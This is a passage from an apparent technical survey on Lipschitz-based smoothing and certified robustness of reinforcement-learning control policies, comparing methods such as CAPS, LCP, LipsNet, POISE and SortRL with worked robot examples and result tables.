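The temporal term, the Grad-CAPS term and Sm are the same for both policies, because both send the same commands along this path. The spatial term of CAPS rises by only 3%, since about one neighbour in 370 lands on the spike. L2C2 would miss the spike, because the robot moves 0.2 cm in the first step, so all the neighbours lie between 0.8 and 1.2 cm, and later neighbourhoods are smaller. Tying neighbours to the motion avoids excessive smoothing but leaves more of the possible sensor errors unchecked.

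CAPS would probably find this spike over thousands of training batches if the policy had only one sensor reading, but a steep region can be far harder to hit when there are many readings. If a policy has 25 readings and a steep region is half as wide as the neighbourhood in each of them, the region fills about one part in 33 million of the neighbourhood, so evenly drawn samples will rarely land in it.

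Better sampling reduces the risk but does not remove it. The redesigned L2C2 prioritizes the worst neighbours in a batch, but only among those it sampled. Kobayashi suggested in 2022 that an adversary could search for the worst neighbour, but this would still yield only an empirical lower bound. Even a dense grid of samples proves nothing about the points between them unless a limit on the slope is already known.

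Penalized policies may still behave better in unfamiliar situations. When Christmann and colleagues lifted their robot off the ground or flipped it over, unpenalized policies tended to send sudden bursts of oscillating commands. With a policy that combined the L2C2 penalty with LipsNet, a network that rescales its own gradient, the robot stopped moving until they set it upright again. They note that their benchmark measures oscillation during operation, not the smoothness of the mapping from observations to actions.

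A proof has to come from the network's weights. Engineers can train a policy with any of these penalties and then use a method such as LipSDP to compute a certified upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. Any valid global bound for the policy with the spike would be at least 2,162, however small the policy's penalty was at the end of training.

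## Penalizing or rescaling the policy's gradient

CAPS and its successors estimate a policy's slope from the difference between two actions, but software can also compute it directly. For a policy with several readings and actions, the slope at an observation is a matrix called the Jacobian, which we write as G. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in action i per unit change in reading j. The spectral norm of G is the steepest change in action at that observation, and for a continuous policy, L is the largest value of this norm over all observations. Training can penalize G at the observations it samples, or the network can divide its output by the size of G.

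### Lipschitz-constrained policies

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, wanted to stop humanoid robots from jittering without hand-tuned reward terms. Their method, LCP, starts from a real constraint: for every observation o and action a, the gradient of log π(a|o) with respect to o must stay below a chosen limit. Nobody can compute that maximum, so they replace it with an average over data from training. They then turn the constraint into a penalty with a fixed weight λ, and training raises

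J − λ × average of ‖∇ₒ log π(a|o)‖²,

where J is again the estimated return. The limit is now only a constant that doesn't affect training, so it drops out. The name survives from the constraint, but the final objective contains no bound and, like any sampled penalty, proves none.

The link to the policy's slope is indirect. For normally distributed actions with a mean μ computed by the network and a fixed standard deviation σ, the gradient of the log-probability is Gᵀ(a − μ)/σ². Its squared length, averaged over the drawn actions, is

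‖G‖_F² / σ²,

where ‖G‖_F is the Frobenius norm. LCP does therefore penalize the slope of the mean action, although each sample measures it in only one random direction. If training can also adjust σ, there is a loophole: doubling σ cuts the penalty to a quarter and leaves the slope unchanged.

Chen and colleagues trained three policies per method and tested them in 1,000 simulated environments for 10 seconds each. Jitter is the third derivative of the action over time.

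| Method | Action jitter | Energy | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 42.19 | 42.68 | 28.87 |
| Low-pass filter | 7.86 | 32.83 | 24.98 |
| Smoothness rewards | 5.74 | 25.92 | 26.56 |
| LCP | 3.21 | 24.57 | 26.03 |

LCP gave the smoothest actions, but its return was 10% lower than that of the unsmoothed policy. Chen and colleagues considered the unsmoothed policy too jittery for a real robot, whereas their LCP policies walked on real humanoids of several designs without further training. The penalty remains in use, for example in *DAMP* (2026), another method for humanoid walking.

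Kobayashi and Yamanaka got a less favourable result when they included LCP in a comparison on three simulated tasks. With noise of standard deviation 0.01 on the observations, LCP made the actions of one algorithm's double-pendulum policy more jittery, and it did not reliably smooth the other policies. They attribute this to the fact that a derivative describes the policy only in a tiny neighbourhood of each observation. Their penalty weight may also have been too low, because they chose it so that training on the double pendulum ran without trouble and then kept it for the other tasks.

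Training takes more computation because it requires differentiating twice, once with respect to the observation and again with respect to the weights. Xie and colleagues describe this added computation as significant.

### Penalizing the whole Jacobian

Xie and colleagues penalize G itself. Their loss is

PPO loss + w × ‖G‖_F²,

with w = 10 for every motion they tried. This covers all directions at once. It is also expensive for an ordinary network. Each training iteration took about 1.5 times as long, and training needed almost twice as many iterations as with other methods.

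Their remedy is a different architecture, the Linear Policy Net, for characters that imitate a recorded motion. The network reads only the recording and outputs a matrix Mₜ and a vector kₜ for each time step. The action is then

aₜ = Mₜs + kₜ + (the recorded joint angles),

where s is the character's measured state. The Jacobian with respect to s is simply Mₜ, which the network has already computed, so the penalty adds very little work.

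Xie and colleagues trained a simulated human on three motions, with three runs per method. The table gives the share of the action signal's energy above 10 Hz, roughly the limit of human motor control.

| Method | Walking | Backflip | Table tennis footwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 8.8% | 26.6% | 27.1% |
| Reward penalty on action changes, weight 0.1 | 5.5% | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| Same, weight 1 | 1.5% | failed to learn | 0.5% |
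| Log-probability penalty (LCP) | 9.5% | 33.5% | 21.0% |
| Jacobian penalty, ordinary network | 2.1% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| Jacobian penalty, Linear Policy Net | 0.9% | 8.7% | 1.3% |

The test that makes LCP look useless here was probably unfair. The LCP formula that Xie and colleagues print penalizes ‖Gᵀ(a − μ)‖² without dividing by σ⁴. With their variance of σ² = 0.01, this averages 0.01 × ‖G‖_F². They gave both penalties a weight of 10, so if their code follows the printed formula, LCP penalized the slope 100 times more weakly than the other penalty did, whereas the original formula would have penalized it 100 times more strongly.

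The reward penalty can be competitive when its weight suits the motion, but a weight of 1, which worked well for walking and footwork, prevented the character from learning the backflip. The Jacobian penalty did not need its weight adjusted for each motion. Its result on the backflip was weaker, plausibly because it limits how the action depends on the state, and the state itself changes very fast in a backflip.

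Unlike the other penalized policies, the Linear Policy Net allows its Lipschitz constant to be computed exactly at each time step. Two measurements s₁ and s₂ at step t lead to actions that differ by Mₜ(s₁ − s₂), so the constant over the whole state space is the spectral norm of Mₜ. A recorded motion has finitely many time steps, so an engineer can compute every norm before the robot moves. Xie and colleagues already stored the matrices in advance for a real four-legged robot with an arm, which then needed no neural network at run time. The constant covers errors in s, but not errors in the raw sensor readings. The design also requires a reference motion, which a policy that must choose where to go doesn't have.

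### Searching for the worst neighbour

A derivative describes the policy only very close to an observation. Suppose the corridor robot with the steep policy (slope 100, cut off at −1 and 1) is 3 cm to the right of the line. Its command is at the limit, so G and both gradient penalties are zero, but a 5 cm sensor error can still flip the command from hard left to hard right.

In ReLU networks, the penalty also does not directly affect the biases b, because within one linear piece G depends on the weights but not on b. Yet the biases help determine where one piece ends and a steeper one begins.

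Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, penalize the worst change within a distance ε instead. Their method, SR²L, adds a weight times the average over visited observations of

max ‖π(o) − π(o + δ)‖², over all δ of size at most ε.

For stochastic policies, a divergence between two distributions replaces the squared distance. When ε is very small and δ is measured in the ℓ2 norm, the maximum squared distance is ε² times the squared spectral norm of G. With a larger ε, the search can cross from one linear piece to another.

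Shen and colleagues approximate the maximum with ten steps of projected gradient ascent, so each policy update requires about ten extra forward and backward passes through the network. The search must start from a random δ because the gradient at δ = 0 is zero. For the robot at 3 cm, with ε = 5 cm, about 30% of random starts land close enough to the line to find the flip. The rest land where the command is flat, so they have no slope to follow. The search gives only an empirical lower bound on the worst change.

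SR²L raised the average return of the TRPO algorithm on four simulated tasks, with less variation between the ten policies trained on each task. However, ε and the penalty's weight were tuned by grid search while unmodified TRPO kept its standard settings, so the comparison favours SR²L.

### LipsNet

LipsNet changes the policy's output instead of penalizing it. Song, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *LipsNet*, attribute fluctuating actions to the high Lipschitz constants of policy networks and propose to constrain those constants by normalizing the gradient. The policy is

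π(o) = C × f(o) / ‖G(o)‖,

where f is an ordinary network, G is now the Jacobian of f, and C is a learned number. A penalty on C during training pushes it down as far as the task allows. The idea is that dividing by the slope leaves a slope of 1, which C then scales to the desired value.

Whether that is true depends on the activation function. In a ReLU network, G is constant within each linear piece, so the slope there is indeed at most C. But G changes abruptly where two pieces meet, while f does not, so the quotient jumps. Take C = 1 and

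f(x) = relu(x) + relu(x − 1),

which has slope 1 between 0 and 1 and slope 2 beyond. Just below x = 1, the policy's output is 1/1 = 1. Just above, it is 1/2. An arbitrarily small sensor error can therefore change the action by 0.5, and the policy has no finite Lipschitz constant, although its slope is 1 on both sides. The original network f had a Lipschitz constant of 2. In a wide network, one neuron switching on usually changes G only a little, so the jumps may be small in practice, but the formula doesn't limit them.

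Smooth activation functions remove the jumps but add another problem, because ‖G‖ now varies continuously with the input. If f(x) = tanh(x) and C = 1, the quotient is sinh(2x)/2, whose slope is 1 at x = 0, 3.8 at x = 1 and 27 at x = 2. The division amplifies the output most where the network was saturated and its slope was already small. Adding a small constant to the denominator prevents division by zero but does not bring the slope back to C.

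C can be a single global target, or it can depend on the observation so that the policy can react strongly where the task demands it. *Robust Locomotion Policy with Adaptive Lipschitz Constraint for Legged Robots* uses a second network to set this local C. The slope of C then adds to the slope of the policy. For example, with f(x) = x, the policy is C(x)·x. If C equals 1 at x = 2 and rises there at a rate of 10 per unit, the policy's slope is 1 + 2 × 10 = 21, not 1.

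So, apart from special cases, C is not a certified bound, either globally or locally. If the network uses ReLU and C is fixed, C limits the change in action only between observations joined by a straight line that stays within one linear piece. LipSDP can't directly provide a certified bound, because it requires fixed matrices and activation functions, and LipsNet divides by a quantity that changes with the observation.

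LipsNet also has to compute a Jacobian for every action it outputs after training. Kobayashi and Yamanaka left such networks out of their comparison because small onboard computers may be too slow for this computation.

LipsNet++, the 2025 successor to LipsNet, penalizes the Jacobian during training instead of dividing by it, and filters the observations before they reach the network. The filter splits a short history of observations into frequencies, multiplies each by a learned weight and converts the result back. This can remove sensor flicker, but a constant offset has frequency zero and passes through in full if the weight for that frequency is 1. If the weights stay fixed after training, the filter is an ordinary linear layer, so engineers can bound the whole policy with the methods for finished networks. They can't easily do this with the original LipsNet.

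### Smoothing the critic instead

An actor learns from its critic, so *POISE* (2026) smooths the critic and leaves the policy's own training rule unchanged. The policy's smoothness depends on how far the critic's highest-rated action moves when the observation changes, and limiting the critic's slope does not ensure that this movement is small, as the earlier critic −y × a showed.

Suppose the corridor robot's critic is −ya − ca²/2. Its preferred action is then −y/c, cut off at the limits. Setting c = 0.5 gives the gentle policy with slope 2, and c = 0.01 gives the steep one with slope 100. If the robot moves by 1 cm, the critic's slope with respect to the action changes by u = 0.01 in both cases, so the differences in what follows come entirely from the curvature c. The preferred action moves by u/c, which is 0.02 for the first critic and 1 for the second. Keeping the old action instead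 would lower the critic's value by u²/(2c), which is 0.0001 for the first and 0.005 for the second.

With several actions, u becomes a vector and the curvature a matrix B, and POISE adds

λκ × average of uᵀ|B|⁻¹u

to the critic's loss. It computes this once for a step the robot actually took and once for the same step with the sign of each reading's change flipped at random. The bars around B mean that negative curvatures count as positive and very small ones are raised to a floor. The factor κ is the average curvature, which training treats as a constant. Training can then lower the loss by making the critic more sharply curved around its best action, and this turned out to be essential. When the developers blocked that route, the smoothing disappeared on all three tasks where they tried it.

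The experiments compared POISE with LipsNet, LipsNet++ and spectral normalization of the critic's second-to-last layer, using TD3 with five training runs per method. Each table cell gives the return, followed by the oscillation score Sm.

| Task | No smoothing | LipsNet | LipsNet++ | Critic spectral normalization | POISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 214 / 1.580 | 220 / 0.427 | 144 / 1.072 | 206 / 1.531 | 240 / 0.110 |
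| Pendulum | −154.5 / 1.900 | −156.5 / 0.871 | −154.2 / 2.242 | −156.3 / 1.221 | −154.4 / 0.272 |
| Reacher | −3.36 / 0.051 | −3.35 / 0.052 | −3.38 / 0.049 | −3.59 / 0.049 | −3.36 / 0.044 |
| Hopper | 3,595 / 2.645 | 3,170 / 2.153 | 3,475 / 2.625 | 3,502 / 2.389 | 3,208 / 0.561 |
| Walker | 4,596 / 1.818 | 5,167 / 1.562 | 5,142 / 1.514 | 4,460 / 1.459 | 4,503 / 0.358 |
| Ant | 4,856 / 2.158 | 4,661 / 1.831 | 4,814 / 2.096 | 5,445 / 2.223 | 5,559 / 0.726 |

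POISE had the lowest Sm on every task in this table, while spectral normalization of the critic lowered Sm by at most 36%. A plain penalty on the critic's slope with respect to the action also had little effect, except on Ant, where a strong penalty halved Sm but cut the return to 1,512. All the networks used SiLU, a smooth variant of ReLU, so LipsNet's C was not a limit on the slope. Adding POISE to LipsNet lowered Sm on every task, by a factor of up to 4.3, but cut the return on Walker from 5,167 to 3,804.

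POISE's weight was chosen for each task from up to six candidates, using the same runs as the reported results, while LipsNet had two candidates. This doesn't explain the gap in smoothness, because a single weight fixed beforehand gave similar results, and so did five new training runs. The returns are less certain. On Hopper, POISE's return was 11% below the unsmoothed policy's in the main runs and 30% above it in the new ones.

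In tests with random observation noise of up to a tenth of each reading's standard deviation, POISE still had much lower scores than the unsmoothed policy, such as 1.06 against 3.56 on Hopper. On the lunar lander, however, the noise raised POISE's score about fourfold. The study did not search for worst-case errors. POISE's theory also describes the critic's preferred action, which the policy network only approximates.

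One direct measurement suggests that smoothing the critic smooths the policy much less. In *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot to walk while penalizing the gradient of a critic that rates states rather than actions. They estimated local Lipschitz constants around 250 recorded steps, for ℓ∞ errors of up to 0.001. The strongest penalty lowered the critic's constant by 97%, from 5.30 to 0.18, but the policy's by only 28%, from 56.7 to 41.1. The penalty may not account for all of the policy's reduction, since their method also trained against worst-case next states. On the real robot, with a much weaker penalty and loads of 2 and 4 kg, successive actions differed less in all six tests, and the robot kept to its commanded speed better in three.

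### Choosing a method

| Method | Extra cost in training | Extra cost per action | What it proves about the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference penalty (CAPS) | 1.2 to 1.3 times the time per update | None | No bound |
| Jacobian penalty, ordinary network | About 1.5 times the time per iteration | None | No bound |
| Jacobian penalty, Linear Policy Net | Very little | None | Exact L at each time step |
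| SR²L | Ten search steps per update | None | No bound |
| LipsNet | A Jacobian for every output | A Jacobian | At most C within a linear piece (ReLU, fixed C) |
| POISE | 2.9 to 5.7 times the time per update | None | No bound |

The CAPS and POISE timings come from the POISE study, and the Jacobian penalty timing comes from Xie and colleagues, so they are only roughly comparable. POISE's computation time grows with the number of actions.

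Difference and gradient penalties are closely related. If CAPS squared its spatial term and used very small noise of standard deviation σ, the average penalty would be σ²‖G‖_F², the same quantity that the Jacobian penalty computes without sampling. The Jacobian penalty's extra computation therefore makes the training signal less noisy but doesn't support a stronger claim about robustness. When sensor errors are large enough to cross between linear pieces of the policy, the difference penalty has the advantage, because it can sample neighbours on the far side of a steep region and detect a change even if the derivative at the starting point is zero.

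A difference penalty is therefore a sensible default, with noise that matches the expected sensor error. A Jacobian penalty makes more sense if the errors are small and the training signal from sampled neighbours is too noisy, or if the task suits a Linear Policy Net. LipsNet is worth trying when smoother motion is the only goal and the onboard computer has spare computing time. It is a poor choice when the policy needs a certificate, because an ordinary network trained with a penalty is easier to bound afterwards.

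## Certifying what the policy will do under perturbation

A certified bound on L gives different guarantees for policies that output a number, such as a steering command, and policies that pick from a list of actions.

### Limits on a continuous action

A sensor error of size at most ε changes a continuous action by at most Lε. How useful this bound is depends on the actuator's range. The corridor robot's command runs from −1 to 1, so with ε = 5 cm the bound rules out no command, whatever the policy would have chosen, once L reaches 2/0.05 = 40 per metre. The bound can be too weak to use at much smaller values of L. For example, if the policy would command 0.3, a gentle right turn, with an accurate sensor, the bound no longer rules out a left turn once L exceeds 0.3/0.05 = 6 per metre.

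| L (per metre) | Lε | Possible commands | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.4 | Still a gentle right turn |
| 10 | 0.5 | −0.2 to 0.8 | No hard left turn |
| 40 | 2 | −1 to 1 | None |

The direction of the turn is certain only if the command is larger in magnitude than Lε. For the gentle policy a = −2y, that means the robot must be more than 5 cm from the line. No controller that relies on this one reading could do better, because when the robot is closer than that, an error of up to 5 cm can put the reading on the wrong side of the line.

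When a policy controls several motors, an ℓ2 bound limits the combined change in their commands. With 12 motors, one command could change by the full Lε if the others stayed the same, but if all 12 changed equally, each could change by at most Lε/√12, or about 29% of Lε.

The Lipschitz bound holds whatever causes the observation error. *STA* (2026), which studies attacks on driving policies with several sensors, applies it to readings that arrive late. The action changes by at most L times the distance between the old reading and the current one. The corridor robot moves at most 0.1 m per step, so with L = 2 a delay of one step changes its command by at most 0.2. For delays of ten steps or more, the bound is vacuous.

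Some policies add random noise to the network's output. If the noise doesn't depend on the observation, the bound applies to the mean action and, for any given draw of the noise, to the action itself. Wu and colleagues state more generally that bounding the network bounds the policy, whether deterministic or random. A policy that always takes the highest-scoring action from a list is an exception.

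### The margin test for discrete actions

Suppose the corridor robot can only choose between left, straight and right. The network scores each command, and the robot takes the one with the highest score. The choice jumps at some positions, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant (*Lipschitz Thinking* makes the same point about classifiers), but the scores do have one. The margin, the gap between the two highest scores, determines how much the scores would have to change before the robot chose a different command.

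The required margin depends on how L measures a change in the scores. If L bounds the change in the ℓ∞ norm, each score can move by up to Lε. At worst, the highest score falls by Lε while the runner-up rises by Lε, so the gap closes by 2Lε. The action cannot change if

margin > 2Lε.

If L bounds the change in the ℓ2 norm, the two scores share a single budget. When the highest falls by u and the runner-up rises by v, u² + v² is at most (Lε)². The sum u + v is then largest when both equal Lε/√2, and the test becomes

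margin > √2 × Lε.

All other actions start from a larger gap, so the same test covers them.

If a robot's policy scores left at 0.62, straight at 0.30 and right at 0.08, the margin is 0.32. With an ℓ∞ constant of 3 and ε = 0.05, the required margin is 2 × 3 × 0.05 = 0.30, so the robot is certain to turn left. With an ℓ2 constant of 5, the required margin is √2 × 5 × 0.05 = 0.354, so the test fails, although the action won't necessarily change. The ℓ2 bound still certifies the left turn for errors up to 0.32/(√2 × 5), or 4.5 cm.

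Using the factor √2 with an ℓ∞ constant produces false certificates. Suppose a policy has only two commands, left with score y and right with score −y, and the robot is 7 cm right of the line. The margin is 0.14 and the ℓ∞ constant is 1. For ε = 8 cm, the correct threshold is 0.16, so the test rightly fails, because the sensor might read 1 cm left of the line. The factor √2 lowers the threshold to 0.113, so the test wrongly certifies the action. The ℓ2 constant of these scores is √2, so a correct ℓ2 test also gives a threshold of 0.16.

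Both tests can be needlessly strict when the scores rise and fall together. Suppose the scores are 5y + 0.4 and 4y, so the margin at y = 0 is 0.4. With ε = 0.05, the ℓ∞ test fails because it requires a margin of 0.5, even though the margin is y + 0.4 and can change by at most 0.05. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) therefore also describes a tighter test that bounds the difference between two scores directly.

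A large margin does not guarantee robustness without a bound on L. In an example from *Lipschitz Thinking*, an ordinary image classifier had a margin of 10.2 on one photograph, but a perturbation of ℓ2 size 0.07 removed it. A Lipschitz-bounded classifier had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same photograph.

Even when L is known, policies that take images as input are difficult to certify in the ℓ2 norm. The video-game error discussed earlier, one grey level per pixel, has an ℓ2 size of 0.66, so at L = 10 certification requires a margin above 9.3.

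Engineers can run the test while the robot is operating, even though they don't know the true state. If the margin at the observation is large enough, the policy chooses the same action for every state within ε of that observation, including the true state. The certificate guarantees only that the sensor error doesn't change the action, which may still be a bad one, such as driving into a wall.

### The SortNet layer

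Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, built a training method called SortRL around the margin test. It is for policies with discrete actions and for errors bounded in the ℓ∞ norm. The policy network consists of SortNet layers, which Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, had developed for image classification. Each neuron takes all outputs x of the previous layer and computes

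w · sort(|x + b|).

Here b is the neuron's own vector of learned constants, the bars take the absolute value of every entry, and the sort puts the results in descending order. The weights in w are fixed, and the i-th largest value has weight (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1), where 0 ≤ ρ < 1. Nie and colleagues set ρ to 0.3, so the weights are 0.7, 0.21, 0.063 and so on.

For example, let x be (0.2, −0.5) and b be (0.1, 0.1). The sum is (0.3, −0.4), sorting the absolute values gives (0.4, 0.3), and the output is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.21 × 0.3 = 0.343.

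If no input moves by more than δ, the output can't either:

1. Adding b leaves the difference between two inputs unchanged.
2. Taking absolute values cannot increase it.
3. Sorting cannot move the k-th largest value by more than δ. At least k entries were at or above the old value, and after the change they are all at or above that value minus δ. The k-th largest therefore falls by at most δ, and the same argument in reverse limits its rise.
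4. The weights are positive and add up to less than 1, so the weighted sum moves by at most δ.

The argument applies to every neuron in every layer. The action scores are the last layer's outputs negated, plus a constant. The whole network therefore has an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the margin test requires only a margin above 2ε.

Ordinary layers can also have an ℓ∞ constant of 1, but this restricts them severely because the absolute weights in each row of the matrix can then add up to at most 1. Suppose a robot should brake if any of ten obstacle detectors switches from 0 to 1. A neuron that treats the detectors alike can give each a weight of at most 0.1, so one detector changes the weighted sum by at most 0.1. The maximum of the ten readings also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it changes by 1 when the first detector switches. A SortNet neuron with ρ = 0 computes such a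 maximum.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues proved that adding layers or neurons doesn't solve this problem. For tasks of this kind with d on–off inputs, there are data sets on which no ordinary Lipschitz network can certify an ℓ∞ radius above 1/(2d), although a radius of 1/2 is possible. With ten detectors, the limit is 0.05 instead of 0.5. MaxMin, the activation function that suits ℓ2 layers, sorts only pairs of values, so it needs many layers to find the maximum of many inputs. On handwritten digits with perturbations of up to 0.3, a MaxMin network had a certified accuracy of 2.0% and SortNet had 93.4%.

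### Training SortRL from a teacher

Sorting is slow, so during training the software instead keeps each value with probability 1 − ρ, sets the rest to zero and takes the maximum. The i-th largest value is the maximum exactly when the software keeps it and drops all the larger ones. This happens with probability (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1), which is also the value's fixed weight, so the expected maximum equals the weighted sum of the sorted values.

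Nie and colleagues also replace the maximum with a smooth approximation, the p-norm, and raise p from 8 to 1,000 during training. The p-norm of n values can enlarge an ℓ∞ error by a factor of n^(1/p). For the 640-neuron layers in their control policies, the factor is 2.2 per layer at p = 8 and 1.006 at p = 1,000. Because it is still above 1 at p = 1,000, a certificate requires exact sorting.

SortNet doesn't work well with ordinary reinforcement learning. Its neurons never output negative numbers, so the values grow from layer to layer unless the software subtracts their average. Estimating that average well requires a stable mix of observations, but the mix changes as the policy improves.

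Nie and colleagues avoid this with policy distillation, in which a student network imitates a finished teacher. They first train an ordinary teacher on accurate observations, using either PPO or DQN, a method that learns to score each action by its expected return. They then record 50,000 to 100,000 observations with the teacher's actions and train a SortNet student on this data set. Its loss is

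λ × (cross-entropy) + (margin loss).

The cross-entropy is low when the teacher's action has a much higher score than the others. A network with L = 1 is limited in how far apart its scores can be, so the software multiplies them by a learned number when computing this term. This scaling doesn't affect the choice of action.

The margin loss is minus the margin if the student agrees with the teacher and the margin is below a threshold θ. Otherwise it is zero, so training doesn't make wrong choices more robust or widen margins that are already sufficient. The threshold is 2ε for control tasks and 2.2ε for video games, where ε is the largest error the policy should withstand. λ decreases during training, so the student first learns to imitate the teacher and then widens its margins.

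The task limits these margins. If the teacher takes different actions at two observations 0.02 apart and the student copies both, the student's margins at those observations can add up to at most 0.04.

### What the SortRL results certify

Nie and colleagues attacked the observations on four control tasks with ten steps of projected gradient descent. SortRL generally kept more of its return than its PPO teacher, especially at ε above 0.1, but it did slightly worse than the teacher on two of the tasks when the observations were accurate.

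For Atari games, they also report the certified action rate, the share of decisions that no error of size ε can change. For each game, the table compares SortRL with the earlier method that did best at 5/255, though in Pong RADIAL-A3C tied with RADIAL-DQN. RADIAL trains policies with a loss based on proved limits on their outputs. The table also includes SA-DQN, an older defence, for Pong.

| Game and method | Clean return | Return under attack, ε = 5/255 | Certified actions, ε = 1/255 |
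|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 29.1 | 99.82% |
| Freeway, SortRL | 33.9 | 33.9 | 99.94% |
| RoadRunner, RADIAL-A3C | 34,825 | 31,545 | 92.33% |
| RoadRunner, SortRL | 43,697 | 40,905 | 99.98% |
| Pong, SA-DQN | 21.0 | −19.75 | 100% |
| Pong, RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 89.49% |
| Pong, SortRL | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist, RADIAL-DQN | 1,349.5 | 1,182.5 | 98.17% |
| BankHeist, SortRL | 1,323.8 | 1,317.8 | 99.69% |

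The certified rates apply to errors of 1/255, a single grey level. The returns at 5/255 only measure the policies' performance against one attack. In Pong, SA-DQN had every action certified at 1/255 but lost nearly every point at 5/255. RADIAL-DQN won every point at 5/255, although a tenth of its actions were uncertified at 1/255.

Returns under attack also depend on how strong the attack is for its size. When Nie and colleagues used stronger attacks of the same size on RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN's return fell from 23,820 to 7,195, while SortRL's fell only from 40,905 to 39,924. A variant of BCL, which gradually strengthens the attacks during training, did better than SortRL in this test, scoring 42,490. At an attack size of 15/255, SortRL led by 32,433 to 25,325.

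The remaining tests used ProcGen, a set of games with levels that the policy has not seen in training. On unseen levels of Jumper, SortRL's score stayed at 4.65 under an attack at 5/255, while its PPO teacher's score fell from 4.22 to 3.15. On unseen levels of Coinrun, SortRL's score fell from 7.33 to 7.20 and the teacher's from 6.65 to 3.36. RADIAL's scores also changed little in either game but were lower than SortRL's.

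Nie and colleagues computed the certified rates from states that the policies visited without perturbations. On BankHeist, about three decisions in 1,000 were uncertified. If the game has no randomness, an attacker limited to perturbations of 1/255 can't change any action or state before the first of these decisions, because the same actions lead to the same states. After that, the attacker may be able to steer the game into unchecked states. A single uncertified step can therefore ruin a guarantee on the total reward, as Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2022) point out in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*.

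The description of the video-game certificates also has a gap. These networks have two ordinary linear layers after the six SortNet layers, and these can enlarge errors. Nie and colleagues use interval bounds to make the linear layers robust, but their formula for the certified rate only checks whether the margin is at least 2ε. This check is valid for the final scores only if the linear layers also have an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which the paper doesn't show.

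### Why the margin cannot be large everywhere

Nie and colleagues state their goal as maximizing return subject to a margin of at least 2ε at every state. Taken literally, this would rule out almost every useful policy. If a policy steers left at one state and right at another, and a continuous path of states connects the two, the action must change somewhere along the path. Because the scores change continuously, the two highest scores are equal at that point and the margin is zero. A policy with a positive margin everywhere must therefore always take the same action. Leino and colleagues likewise note that only a degenerate classifier can be robust at every input.

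Digital images don't form a continuous space, but the conclusion still holds if every possible image counts as a state. Any image can be turned into any other by changing each pixel one grey level at a time. With ε = 1/255, none of these steps may change the action, so the policy must take the same action on all images. A policy can meet the condition and still use several actions only if the states that occur in practice fall into separate groups, with wide enough gaps between groups that require different actions.

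SortRL doesn't depend on this condition in practice. Its margin loss applies only to recorded observations, and its certified rate is calculated state by state. The certificate holds only at states where the margin has been checked.

The location of the uncertified states matters as well as their number. The corridor robot scores left as y and right as −y, so for ε = 5 cm the test certifies every position more than 5 cm from the line. A robot that drives well stays closer than that, so its certified action rate would be zero. A wrong turn near the line does little harm, but in other tasks a wrong action may be most dangerous in the uncertified states.

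Leino and colleagues handle uncertified inputs by adding an output that means "no certified answer". Its score is the runner-up's score plus the most that an error could narrow the gap between the top two answers, so it scores highest whenever the gap is smaller than that amount. A robot could respond to this output by slowing down or switching to a simpler controller.

An attacker might then try to trigger this fallback. An error of size ε can reduce the margin by up to 2Lε in the ℓ∞ case, so the fallback is certain to stay off only where the margin at the true state exceeds 4Lε.

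### Global bounds, local bounds and randomized smoothing

For the steep corridor policy (−100y, cut off at −1 and 1), the global Lipschitz bound is vacuous at ε = 5 cm, although an error of that size can't change the command when the robot is 30 cm to the right of the line. Bound propagation can prove that the command stays the same by passing a whole set of possible inputs through the network. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. The reading lies between 0.25 and 0.35 m, so −100y lies between −35 and −25, and the command after the cutoff is always −1.

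Interval bounds become loose when a network combines values that vary together. For x between 0.1 and 0.2, relu(x + 1) − relu(x) is always 1, but interval arithmetic subtracts a number between 0.1 and 0.2 from one between 1.1 and 1.2, which gives a range of 0.9 to 1.1. Tighter methods track how neurons depend on the same input, but they take longer. All local methods must repeat the calculation for every new observation, whereas engineers can compute a global Lipschitz constant L once, before the robot moves.

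A global bound can certify as many inputs as local bounds if training adapts the network to it. Leino and colleagues proved that if local bounds certify a finite set of inputs for one network, there is another network that makes the same predictions on those inputs and whose global bound certifies them all. The proof uses the fact that certified inputs with different predictions must be more than 2ε apart. A score that grows at a constant rate with distance from a boundary halfway between them has equal local and global Lipschitz constants. However, training may not find this network, and the computed bound on its Lipschitz constant L may be too loose to certify the inputs.

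Zhang, Jiang and colleagues compared both approaches on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 10,000 test images. At ε = 8/255, SortNet had a certified accuracy of 40.4%, compared with 35.0% for the best network certified by interval-based methods. Certifying the whole test set took 8 seconds for SortNet and 4 seconds for the other network. At ε = 2/255, a network certified by mixed-integer optimization reached 60.5% and SortNet reached 56.9%, but the optimization took about 100,000 seconds, or 10 seconds per image. Each method used a differently trained network, so these figures reflect training as well as certification.

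Randomized smoothing works with any network, even one without a finite Lipschitz constant. It adds normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ to the observation many times and takes the action that wins most often. If the two most frequent actions have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the winner cannot change for ℓ2 errors smaller than

(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. *Lipschitz Thinking* explains that this is itself a margin test, because Φ⁻¹ of each smoothed probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the original network.

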